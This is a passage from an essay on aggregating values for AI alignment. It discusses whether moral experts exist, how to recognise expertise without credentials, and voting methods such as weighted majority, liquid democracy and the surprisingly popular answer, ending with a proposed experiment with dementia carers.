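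They present the moral graph as an early example of a thick model. They suggest that AI representatives could use such graphs to respond to new situations when decisions can't wait for a public vote. This would extend the problem of uncast votes, because the representatives would apply people's earlier judgments to questions those people had never seen.

The 2025 paper reports no new trial of the method. It repeats the 89 per cent figure but describes it in a third way, as the share who thought both the process and its output were fair. It calls thick models "still mostly theoretical". It also asks whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work with larger and more diverse populations, and what mathematical guarantees such methods can offer.

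The Meaning Alignment Institute had not announced a second public trial in its posts by February 2026. In 2023 it planned one with 100 questions and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting the participants and running the AI models would cost $50,000.

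## Whether anyone is an expert about values

Giving experts more say about values makes sense only if some people understand values better than others. The hope that a moral graph will rank wiser values highest depends on the same assumption. Estlund accepts the assumption but denies that understanding values better gives anyone authority. People who would leave only the methods to experts don't need the assumption, because their experts need to know only which methods work.

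Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, traces some of the doubt about ethics expertise to the assumption that it is a single thing. At least four kinds matter for the abortion example:

| Kind of expertise | What it could add | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing relevant facts | How often women regret following their family's advice | Brennan, and supporters of dividing the work |
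| Reasoning well about principles | Whether two of the assistant's rules contradict each other | Mill, who expected educated people to judge the common good better |
| Practical wisdom | Whether this woman wants advice or just someone to listen | Supporters of the moral graph |
| First-hand experience | Which well-meant advice feels like pressure | Supporters of the moral graph, who treat it as a sign of wisdom |

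People can have one of these without the others. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad's remark that ethical theory helps people act rightly no more than the mathematics of a ball's flight helps them play golf. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) stress tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words.

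Hardly anyone objects to relying on experts for facts. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath said that a student might reasonably accept a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each of them did. McGrath calls this impure moral deference. In pure moral deference, someone adopts another person's moral view because that person seems to be a better moral judge, even though both know the same facts. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether such judges exist.

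### The case for moral experts

Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that people can be moral experts, when many leading philosophers thought that they had no moral advice to give as philosophers. One of them, Gilbert Ryle, held that being good depends on caring rather than knowing. He argued that nobody forgets the difference between right and wrong, so being honest does not make someone an expert at anything.

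Singer replied that honesty is easy compared with deciding what to do when values conflict. For example, if a rich man overpays you, should you tell him or give the money to famine relief? Answering well takes information, a way of combining it with one's moral views, and care not to be biased by one's own interests. Singer concluded that people who know the arguments and have time to think should reach well-founded answers more often than people who don't.

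His 2015 lecture also shows a limit of such reasoning. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to spend a similar sum on saving a child abroad. Singer thinks these beliefs conflict, but admits that someone could remove the conflict by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. Logic can show that someone's beliefs need to change without showing which one to drop. If a participant wants the assistant never to influence a personal decision and also to send the woman to her priest, a philosopher can point out the contradiction, but the participant has to choose which demand to give up.

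In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) says that philosophers can help people make more informed choices, and that people may still disagree about how much weight to give each theory's costs and benefits.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, makes the bolder claim that moral philosophers are generally more reliable on moral questions than the average person. He argues that people who are unsure whether it would be wrong to do something, such as take a certain job, often gather information, talk to friends and look for their own biases before deciding. They wouldn't bother unless they expected their later selves to judge better. Moral philosophers do this for a living, and they also know what others have written and face objections from colleagues. Lohmar doesn't claim that they are as reliable as engineers or doctors.

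The argument is plausible for careful thought in general, but it is less clear how much of the improvement is in moral judgment. The person considering the job may judge better mainly because she has learned what the company does. Lohmar tries to rule this out by imagining someone who already has all the facts and gains only time, reading and discussion. He finds it "highly plausible" that she would become more reliable, but he has no measurements to show it.

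### Doubts about moral experts

David Archard, in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), rejects several familiar objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree. His own objection is that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, disputes this.

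A shared starting point does not make everyone equally good at working out what follows. Many people understand the basic rules of arithmetic, but few can prove a difficult theorem. Archard concedes that only philosophers may be able to develop a full set of moral judgments, but he thinks respect for autonomy and democracy should stop philosophers from wanting other people to defer to them.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out two of McGrath's doubts about the evidence for moral expertise. Nobody has an uncontroversial, independent way to check who is getting moral questions right, and long study has not brought philosophers to agree. McGrath also finds it just as plausible that the best moral training is an upbringing by virtuous people who spend little time on arguments. If so, organisers who chose people for their skill in reasoning might miss those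 with the most practical wisdom.

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath raised a problem for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If moral truths are hard to find, some people should be better at finding them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as relying on a geographer. But it sounds odd when a man says he is a vegetarian only because his wife told him that eating meat is wrong, though it would not sound odd if he said he turned left because she has a better sense of direction.

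One explanation is that there is no moral truth for the wife to know. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests another, that people find it strange to defer to someone no better placed than they are. McGrath makes a similar comparison with a mathematician who simply adopts the answers of an equally good one. She sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference, but thinks the experts are hard to identify.

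The fact that deference seems odd is therefore weak evidence that moral experts don't exist. This oddness also matters less for voting than for private belief. If the 60 people with first-hand experience had three votes each, the other 940 would have to abide by the result, but nobody would have to change their mind.

### Disagreement among experts

In *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, Cross (2015) argues that when philosophers with similar credentials disagree about a practical issue, other people have no good reason to defer to them. This is hard to dispute on a yes/no question. If experts divide evenly, half of them are wrong, and following one at random is no better than tossing a coin.

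But experts can disagree with each other and still know more than everyone else. Two advisers who are each independently right 80 per cent of the time will disagree on 32 per cent of yes/no questions. Experts may also agree about which answers are bad. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, the public divides evenly among all ten, and the experts divide evenly between two, one of which is right. A random expert is then right half the time, and a random member of the public a tenth of the time. There is good reason to trust the experts when they reject the other eight answers, though nobody should defer to them on the choice between the last two.

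Disagreement doesn't settle whether moral truth exists either. Enoch tentatively concludes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement is a much smaller problem for realists than people often think. Singh reaches a similar conclusion about long-standing disagreement among expert moral philosophers.

### What first-hand experience adds

Experience gives people facts that others lack, such as what it is like when a parent keeps asking about a decision, but it can also distort their judgment. McGrath mentions Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger who is right, because their involvement makes it hard for them to tell.

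Sherman runs into this problem when he defends same-sex marriage. He knows many gay people and thinks this makes him a better judge of the question, but opponents could answer that his friends have influenced him. He therefore proposes three conditions for claiming an advantage in a moral dispute:

1. Most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
2. Even those who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it.
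3. There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

Sherman argues that willingness to consider that one might be wrong meets these conditions, because people who refuse to consider it will never correct their mistakes.

By this test, the 60 can claim to know better which kinds of advice feel like pressure. Few people would deny it, and those who have never faced the decision may not realise what they don't know. The 60 could less easily claim that their experience makes them right to put independence above faith. Some religious participants would reply that a frightening experience is a poor guide to what matters most, and the 60 disagreed among themselves.

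### How trained philosophers judge moral puzzles

If training improves moral judgment, philosophers should at least be harder to sway with irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

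Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In the "switch" version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other version, the only way to save the five is to put a person in the boxcar's path, either by pushing him off a footbridge or dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

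Participants rated the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Among those who read the footbridge version, 24 per cent rated the two actions equally good or bad when the switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. The order therefore changed the comparison for at least 21 per cent of them.

The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two actions equally varied from 26 to 56 per cent depending on the order. Among other philosophers, it varied from 42 to 52 per cent. The larger shift among specialists could be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialising reduced the effect.

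Participants also chose between two responses to disasters. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The first response saves 200 for certain, and the second has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same responses described by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

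The wording thus changed the answers of at least 47 per cent of the philosophers. If both wordings were equally common, philosophers would choose the gamble about 56 per cent of the time and the certain option about 44 per cent, so at best they would do little better than chance. But both options save the same number of people on average, and someone who considers them equally good could let the wording decide without making a moral mistake.

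Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but order and wording influenced them just as much. This is much less reflection than Lohmar has in mind, but many of the philosophers had already spent years studying and discussing problems like these. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem, or a stable opinion about it before the study, did no better.

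Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that philosophers also judge an action differently depending on whether they or somebody else performs it. The bias was about as large as non-philosophers' but went in the opposite direction. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on order effects.

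These results count most strongly against trusting philosophers' immediate verdicts on particular cases. The evidence on general principles is more mixed. About 60 per cent of the philosophers agreed that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, whichever version of the trolley problem they had seen first. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the figure was 62 per cent with one order and 46 per cent with the other. Other researchers have found philosophers unusually good at simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. So philosophers may be better than most people at spotting bad arguments without being better at judging cases. None of these experiments tests practical wisdom, which written puzzles can hardly measure.

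### How stable ordinary moral choices are

Ordinary people sometimes change their moral choices even when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers showed six pairs repeatedly, changing the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repetition harder to notice.

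In one repeated pair of patients, the first would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited longer and could work 30 hours. Across all sessions, people chose the first patient 63 per cent of the time. On average, each participant chose the patient they favoured more often 86 per cent of the time. Someone with that rate would give different answers on two random occasions about 24 per cent of the time.

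On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people repeated their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time. Across both studies, they chose differently in about 10 to 18 per cent of answers on controversial pairs, and more often on the pairs they found difficult. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem.

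A person who finds two patients equally deserving has no reason to keep choosing the same one, so changing one's answer isn't always a mistake. Random changes tend to cancel out in a large vote, though Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure this. Such changes are more of a problem for a small panel, or for an arrow in a moral graph that depends on 15 people. Order and wording push most people in the same direction, so adding voters would not remove their effects. Organisers could reduce them by varying the order and wording between participants.

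### If no values are correct

Some philosophers think moral judgments cannot be true or false. A. J. Ayer held that they express attitudes. Bertrand Russell thought that calling something good amounts to wishing that everyone desired it.

If they are right, nobody can be more competent than anyone else at choosing values, so neither Condorcet's jury theorem nor the formula that weights votes by competence applies. A majority of 10,000 would be no more likely to be right than a majority of ten, and a panel of supposed moral experts would have strong feelings about values but no special knowledge of them.

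Knowledge of facts would still matter. Russell accepted that once people have chosen an aim, science can show which actions achieve it. People could also still contradict themselves, and someone skilled at reasoning could help them notice. Singer pointed out in 1972 that even C. L. Stevenson, who thought moral language mainly expresses attitudes, did not imply that everyone's moral views are equally good.

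A group would still need a way to decide, and it could look for a fair procedure or a compromise. It might choose the median because it is the result closest to people's answers overall. It might also give the 60 extra weight because the advice affects them more. But fairness is also a value, so if no values are correct, nobody can prove that equal votes are the correct procedure. People could adopt equal votes only because they want to settle disputes on terms that most of them can accept.

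Most people are probably unsure whether values can be correct. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* notes that this uncertainty is one of the main motives for democratic methods, but that it fits poorly with the jury theorem, which assumes an objective answer. The paper describes another defence of these methods, which works even if correct values exist. As long as nobody can show which values are right, a political justification, such as giving everyone affected a say, has to replace a theoretical one.

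### Wiser without a final standard

Klingefjord and colleagues hope to avoid this dispute with an idea from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. On this view, a person who adopts a wiser value no longer needs the old one. The new value may correct an error or omission in the old one, which Taylor calls an "epistemic gain". Or it may balance the old value against others, for example by showing when honesty should come before tact. Chang calls this a "more comprehensive value".

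Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that moral scepticism has distorted modern ideas of practical reason. He says people try to work out what something is by asking how anyone could know it. Klingefjord and colleagues take from Taylor the view that people can recognise a particular change as an improvement without first proving an ultimate moral principle, just as they can tell that a corrected map is better than the old one without seeing a perfect map.

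For example, a counsellor might encourage every woman considering an abortion to talk to her family. Then one client does so, and her father becomes violent. From then on, the counsellor first asks each client whom she feels safe with. She still cares about family support, but she has learned about a risk her old approach missed. A Catholic and an atheist could both see this as progress and still disagree about abortion.

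But people can stop needing a value because they have become worse. Suppose the counsellor is exhausted and starts to value short calls. She no longer feels the need to ask about family, and may sincerely believe that long conversations only prolong distress. The definition excludes this change only if the new value fails to clarify what was "really important" about the old one. Deciding whether the new value clarifies this requires some view of what matters in counselling, though not a complete moral theory.

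People can also move in opposite directions. One woman stops relying on her church and comes to see independence as wiser, while another gives up independence for faith. Each has lived by both values and no longer needs the old one. The definition allows both judgments because it describes only what a person considers wiser. It therefore can't determine a single arrow for everyone, and the 2024 trial used a majority vote to do that. Calling the result wise still assumes that there is a fact about which value is wiser that the majority could get right.

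Taylor and Chang's approach therefore makes a final standard unnecessary, but it still needs some standard for telling an improvement from other changes. One possible standard is which value people prefer after living by both. This would be a question of fact, so the jury theorem and competence weights would apply again, with a participant's competence being the probability that they predict the preference correctly. First-hand experience would probably help with these predictions. But people may prefer the value they ended up with simply because they have got used to it.

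## Whether new expertise can be recognised

People who agree that some participants understand a value better than others may still disagree about how to identify them. Most ways of giving experts more influence start with a list of people, such as graduates, doctors or those who passed an exam. Klingefjord and colleagues briefly object that choosing experts beforehand "prevents new expertise from being recognized".

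The fuller argument is that credentials record what institutions valued in the past, so people whose knowledge is recent, local or unofficial often have none. If organisers fix the list of experts before the process begins, they cannot give these people more weight later, however much they turn out to know. For example, if a state changed its abortion law last month, women who have faced the decision since then may know which clinics still take patients, while a panel of doctors appointed a year ago may not.

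This favours an open process only if the other participants would recognise the missing experts. Otherwise, those experts would each have one vote and little influence, much as they would with a fixed list.

### Experts without credentials

The sociologist Steven Epstein studied one such group, AIDS activists, in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the late 1980s, researchers testing AIDS drugs preferred patients who took no other medicines, because their results were easier to interpret. Activists, many of them without scientific training, pointed out that desperate patients broke such rules. Some lied about other drugs to get into a trial, and some shared their pills so that nobody would get only a placebo. Trials that assumed patients would follow every rule could therefore give misleading results.

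The activists taught themselves the language of medicine and statistics, and found allies among government statisticians who already doubted the strict trial designs. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during trials. Activists also gained voting seats on the committees that planned federal trials.

Brian Wynne's 1992 study *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* is about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of their sheep. Officials expected the problem to last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The government's scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it stayed available to plants.

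The farmers knew a great deal about sheep, though little about caesium. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, so the results would mean little. The scientists carried on but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without certificates, not ordinary members of the public. If so, Wynne's study is a reason to look for expertise outside official lists, but not a reason to think that everyone knows equally much. The knowledge in both studies was mainly factual, about how patients and sheep behave. Statisticians with credentials recognised the activists' argument, and a failed experiment proved the farmers right, without a public vote in either case.

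### Revised lists and false experts

Organisers are free to revise their lists, as defenders of lists can point out. The AIDS committees did so when they gave activists seats, but only after the activists had spent years studying and protesting, while patients were dying. A two-week public consultation would be over before anyone revised the list.

A stronger reply is that open processes also admit false experts. In the 1980s, many AIDS patients took the drug dextran sulfate, and activists demanded access to it, before researchers found that the body hardly absorbs it as a pill. Credentials don't prevent such mistakes either. Peter Duesberg, a virologist and member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS.

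False experts are a bigger problem if they outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants have knowledge that isn't reflected in any credential, and 50 others are just as confident but wrong. If everyone else comes to trust 80 per cent of the real experts and 20 per cent of the false ones, they will follow 8 real experts and 10 false ones. To follow about three real experts for each false one, they would have to reduce the share of false experts they trust to 5 per cent. Trusting the wrong people can also produce worse results than equal voting, just as relying on a wrong credential can.

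### Learning from mistakes

One way to tell real experts from false ones is to track who gets things right. In 1989, the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a rule for this called weighted majority. In its standard form, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the group picks the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. Once the right answer is known, everyone who was wrong loses a fraction η of their weight, where η is at most one half.

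If there are N participants and the best of them makes m mistakes, the group makes at most

2(1 + η)m + (2 ln N)/η

mistakes. To see why, note that whenever the group is wrong, people with at least half of the total weight were wrong. The total therefore shrinks by at least a fraction η/2. It starts at N, so after M group mistakes it is at most N(1 − η/2)^M. The best participant alone still has a weight of (1 − η)^m, which cannot be more than the total. Comparing these two quantities gives the limit on M.

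For 1,000 participants, η = 1/2 and a best participant who makes 5 mistakes, the formula gives 15 + 27.6, so the group makes at most 42 mistakes. The formula slightly overstates the limit, and solving the comparison exactly gives 36. With a million participants, the formula's limit rises only to 70. Organisers can therefore let in huge numbers of unqualified people while raising the limit only a little, because people who are often wrong soon lose their influence. The guarantee holds even if people's errors are not independent.

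But it is useful only over many questions. Making 42 mistakes in 1,000 decisions is excellent, but making 42 in 50 is worse than tossing a coin, which would give about 25.

A track record, like a credential, describes the past. With η = 1/2, someone who has been wrong 15 times has about a thousandth of the weight of someone who has been wrong 5 times. If the first person has just learned something important, it will barely affect the group's answer. Mark Herbster and Warmuth later reduced this problem with a version that redistributes a little weight after each question, so that people with poor records can regain influence faster.

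The greatest obstacle to applying the rule to votes on values is that someone must first establish who was right. If the AI assistant sends a woman to her family, she could report a year later whether this helped, but not how she would have felt if the assistant had left the decision to her. And if she felt better but her sister thought she had done wrong, somebody would have to decide whose verdict counts.

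### When nobody learns the right answer

*Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) considers groups that never find out who was right. In its model, a judge estimates each expert's competence by how often the two of them agree. The judge may be less competent than the experts.

One of their examples has five experts, who are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The group is right 82 per cent of the time with equal votes and 90 per cent with the best possible weights. A judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time would agree with the best expert 58 per cent of the time and with each of the three weakest 52 per cent. Weights based on these small differences in agreement make the group right 89.8 per cent of the time. So in principle, a judge who knows little can still tell which experts know more.

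The judge would need several hundred questions to reliably distinguish 58 per cent agreement from 52 per cent. The method also requires a judge who is right more than half the time. If the judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, agreement with the judge suggests error, and the best expert gets the lowest score. As a result, the group is right only about 10 per cent of the time.

If the judges who score experts share a mistake, anyone who recognises it will look incompetent to them. This is a serious problem for new expertise. An AIDS activist who understood why patients broke the rules would have disagreed with most researchers on the questions where that knowledge mattered. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging several judges' scores can restore the best weights, but only if the judges' errors about each expert balance out in a particular way. They doubt that this happens in many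 real situations.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

In liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then C casts three votes. People who don't know the answer to a question need only know who understands it. Nobody draws up a list of experts beforehand, so an expert without credentials could end up with thousands of votes.

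In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) showed that delegation can make a group less accurate than direct voting, even if everyone delegates only to people who are more competent. In their simplest example, one person is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If the others all correctly recognise that person as the best judge and delegate to them, the group loses everyone else's information and is right 80 per cent of the time. If 101 people voted directly, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

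They then proved that no rule can avoid this problem if people decide whether to delegate by looking only at their own acquaintances. Any such rule that improves on direct voting in some large groups does substantial harm in others. To improve on direct voting, the rule must make some people delegate, but one can then construct a large group in which many people are in the same position as those who delegate, and all their votes go to the same few experts. When those experts are wrong, the group is wrong too, although a direct vote would almost certainly have been right.

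A central organiser can prevent this by limiting how many votes anyone may collect. Kahng and colleagues prove that a suitable limit works if nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. They also mention a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party who collected so many votes that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his vote "was like a decree".

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable result by studying typical outcomes rather than the worst case. In its models, anyone can delegate to anyone else, partly at random. As the group grows, one person becomes very unlikely to collect a dangerous share of the votes.

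In one of these models, delegation can help even if people recognise only their own ignorance and not who the experts are. People who know less delegate more often, but choose their delegates at random. Suppose half of a group is right 70 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. If a tenth of the first half and half of the second delegate, those who still vote are right 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for the whole group.

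Shared errors are a problem here too. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) shows that delegating to people with higher average competence can make decisions worse when people delegate before a public report that may help some voters and mislead others.

For example, suppose 800 people are right 60 per cent of the time, whether the report is accurate or misleading. Another 200 are right 95 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 30 per cent when it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally common, the 200 have the higher average, 62.5 per cent. A direct vote by all 1,000 would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the 800 delegated their votes evenly among the 200, the group would be right only about half the time, because it would be wrong whenever the report was misleading.

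Gilbert and colleagues suggest delegating only to people who judge better after either kind of report. Their model assumes that voters know who these people are, and they leave for future work how anyone could find this out.

### How people delegate in experiments

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 people in groups whose members knew each other, such as classes and company workshops. Participants saw a topic, such as landmarks or football results, and either answered eight yes/no questions or delegated them to someone they named. Those who delegated had to answer the questions later, so the researchers could estimate everyone's competence.

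People delegated 47 per cent of the time, and those who knew less did so more often. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that someone who was right 43 per cent of the time would delegate about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 36 per cent for someone who was right 88 per cent of the time. More competent people were also more likely to receive votes. Both tendencies were statistically clear but weak, with correlations of about 0.17 in magnitude. *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, by Revel, Halpern and colleagues, reports an earlier set of experiments with 101 people, in which those who delegated also had less expertise on average than those they chose.

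This is the best evidence that non-experts can tell who knows more, at least among acquaintances and on factual topics. It is weaker evidence that delegation improves decisions. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) points out that delegation did not significantly increase the share of correct answers in the experiments by Berinsky and colleagues.

Mooers and colleagues tested what people do when they already know who the experts are. In their first experiment, 300 people, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each participant received a hint and learned how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70 per cent of the time, and other people's between 50 and 70 per cent. In theory, a group of five with one expert does best when about a fifth of the others delegate their votes, which raises the group's accuracy from 71.7 to 73.1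 per cent. In a group of 15 with three experts, the best share is about a sixth.

Participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have. Mooers and colleagues suggest that people compared their own hint with the expert's and forgot that others might delegate too. If your hint is 55 per cent reliable and the expert's is 70 per cent, delegating looks obviously right because it would be right if nobody else were voting.

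In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. The experts were those who had recently scored in the top fifth. Other participants could delegate to them or, in a separate version, abstain.

The rules usually produced the same decision, so the raw results of the first experiment showed no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers therefore used the data from both experiments to simulate each one 100,000 times, and looked only at decisions on which the rules disagreed. The table shows how often an ordinary majority vote did better on these decisions:

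| Task | Group size | Majority vote beat delegation | Majority vote beat voting with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5 | 70 per cent of simulations | 44 per cent |
| Boxes | 15 | 67 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Dots | 5 | 87 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Dots | 15 | 97 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Dots | 125 | 95 per cent | 48 per cent |

These percentages make the gap look larger than it was. In groups of five, the most likely result was that the majority vote was right on 54 per cent of the disputed decisions and delegation on 46 per cent. Still, delegation did worse in every case, even though the experimenters had identified the experts correctly. Abstention did better than delegation and does not require anyone to know who the experts are.

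Delegating decisions about values raises further problems. People who join an online consultation are usually strangers, but Berinsky and colleagues and Revel and colleagues both needed groups with social ties. Participants would also probably delegate to people who share their views. Someone who thinks the woman's faith should come first might choose a priest, and someone who disagrees might choose a women's rights campaigner. Delegation would then represent both views without either person having recognised a wiser value than their own.

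### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The method needs neither a track record nor acquaintances.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 per cent say yes and predict on average that 80 per cent of people will agree. The 35 per cent who say no know that this is a common mistake, and predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction is then

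0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5 per cent for yes.

Yes is less popular than predicted, with 65 per cent of the answers. No wins because it has 35 per cent, more than the predicted 23.5.

This works because people who aren't certain of the answer allow for both possibilities when they predict the result. If Philadelphia really were the capital, perhaps 90 per cent of people would say yes, because hardly anyone would have learned otherwise. Uncertain people therefore predict between 65 and 90 per cent, depending on how likely they think each possibility is. The actual result is at the bottom of this range, so yes falls short of the average prediction. If Philadelphia were the capital, the result would be at the top of the range, so yes would exceed the average prediction and win.

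Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on 490 questions, including ones about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting.

The method is also a form of equal voting. It relies on the fact that experts often know that other people are likely to be mistaken. An AIDS activist in 1988, for example, could have predicted fairly well what most researchers would say about strict trials. But the other participants don't recognise the expert. They give their own answers and predictions, and the calculation finds the better answer even if they don't see that it is better.

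This method is difficult to apply to values. The explanation above relies on people expecting different votes depending on what is true, and it is unclear how their expectations should change depending on how wise a value is. A view can also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If 20 per cent of people hold a racist view and others expect only 10 per cent to hold it, the method picks the racist view.

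A small group might win by accident or by manipulation. Suppose the 60 people with first-hand experience all choose one value and the other 940 choose another. If the 940 expect 5 per cent to disagree with them, and the 60 pretend to expect nobody to share their view, the average prediction is 4.7 per cent. The actual share is higher, at 6 per cent, so the 60 win whether or not they are right.

### An experiment on values

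None of these studies shows whether people can recognise a wiser value they would not have come up with themselves. The moral graph trial couldn't show it either, because it had no independent measure of wisdom. A better experiment would need such a measure, for example which of two values people prefer after living by both.

Researchers could recruit people who look after a parent with dementia and have an AI assistant advise each of them for two months. The advice would put the parent's independence first in one month and the parent's safety first in the other, in random order. The carers would then say which approach they want to continue. The random order would help to separate a real preference from attachment to the most recent approach. Grouping the answers by situation would show which value carers prefer when, for instance, the parent lives alone.

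A second group of about 1,000 people, nearly all without such experience, would try to predict these preferences. Researchers would hide among them a few carers who had predicted well in a pilot study and a larger number who had been just as confident but predicted badly. Both groups of carers would explain their views to the others. The researchers would then compare an ordinary vote, a panel of doctors and social workers, delegation, the surprisingly popular answer and a moral graph with stories written in both directions.

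Some questions should concern recent changes, such as a new tracking device that credentialed experts have hardly used. If the open methods beat the panel mainly on these questions, the objection from new expertise would be correct on an important point. If the carers who predicted badly gained as much influence as those who predicted well, participants would be responding to confidence instead of insight.

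The experiment would need roughly 350 questions for each method to distinguish reliably between one that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 70 per cent of the time. It would need fewer if every method answered the same questions, but the 2024 moral graph trial used only three.

Someone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's preferences could still reject the result. So could someone who thinks the researchers asked the wrong people, since the parents also have to live with the advice and might prefer more independence than their carers would choose for them.
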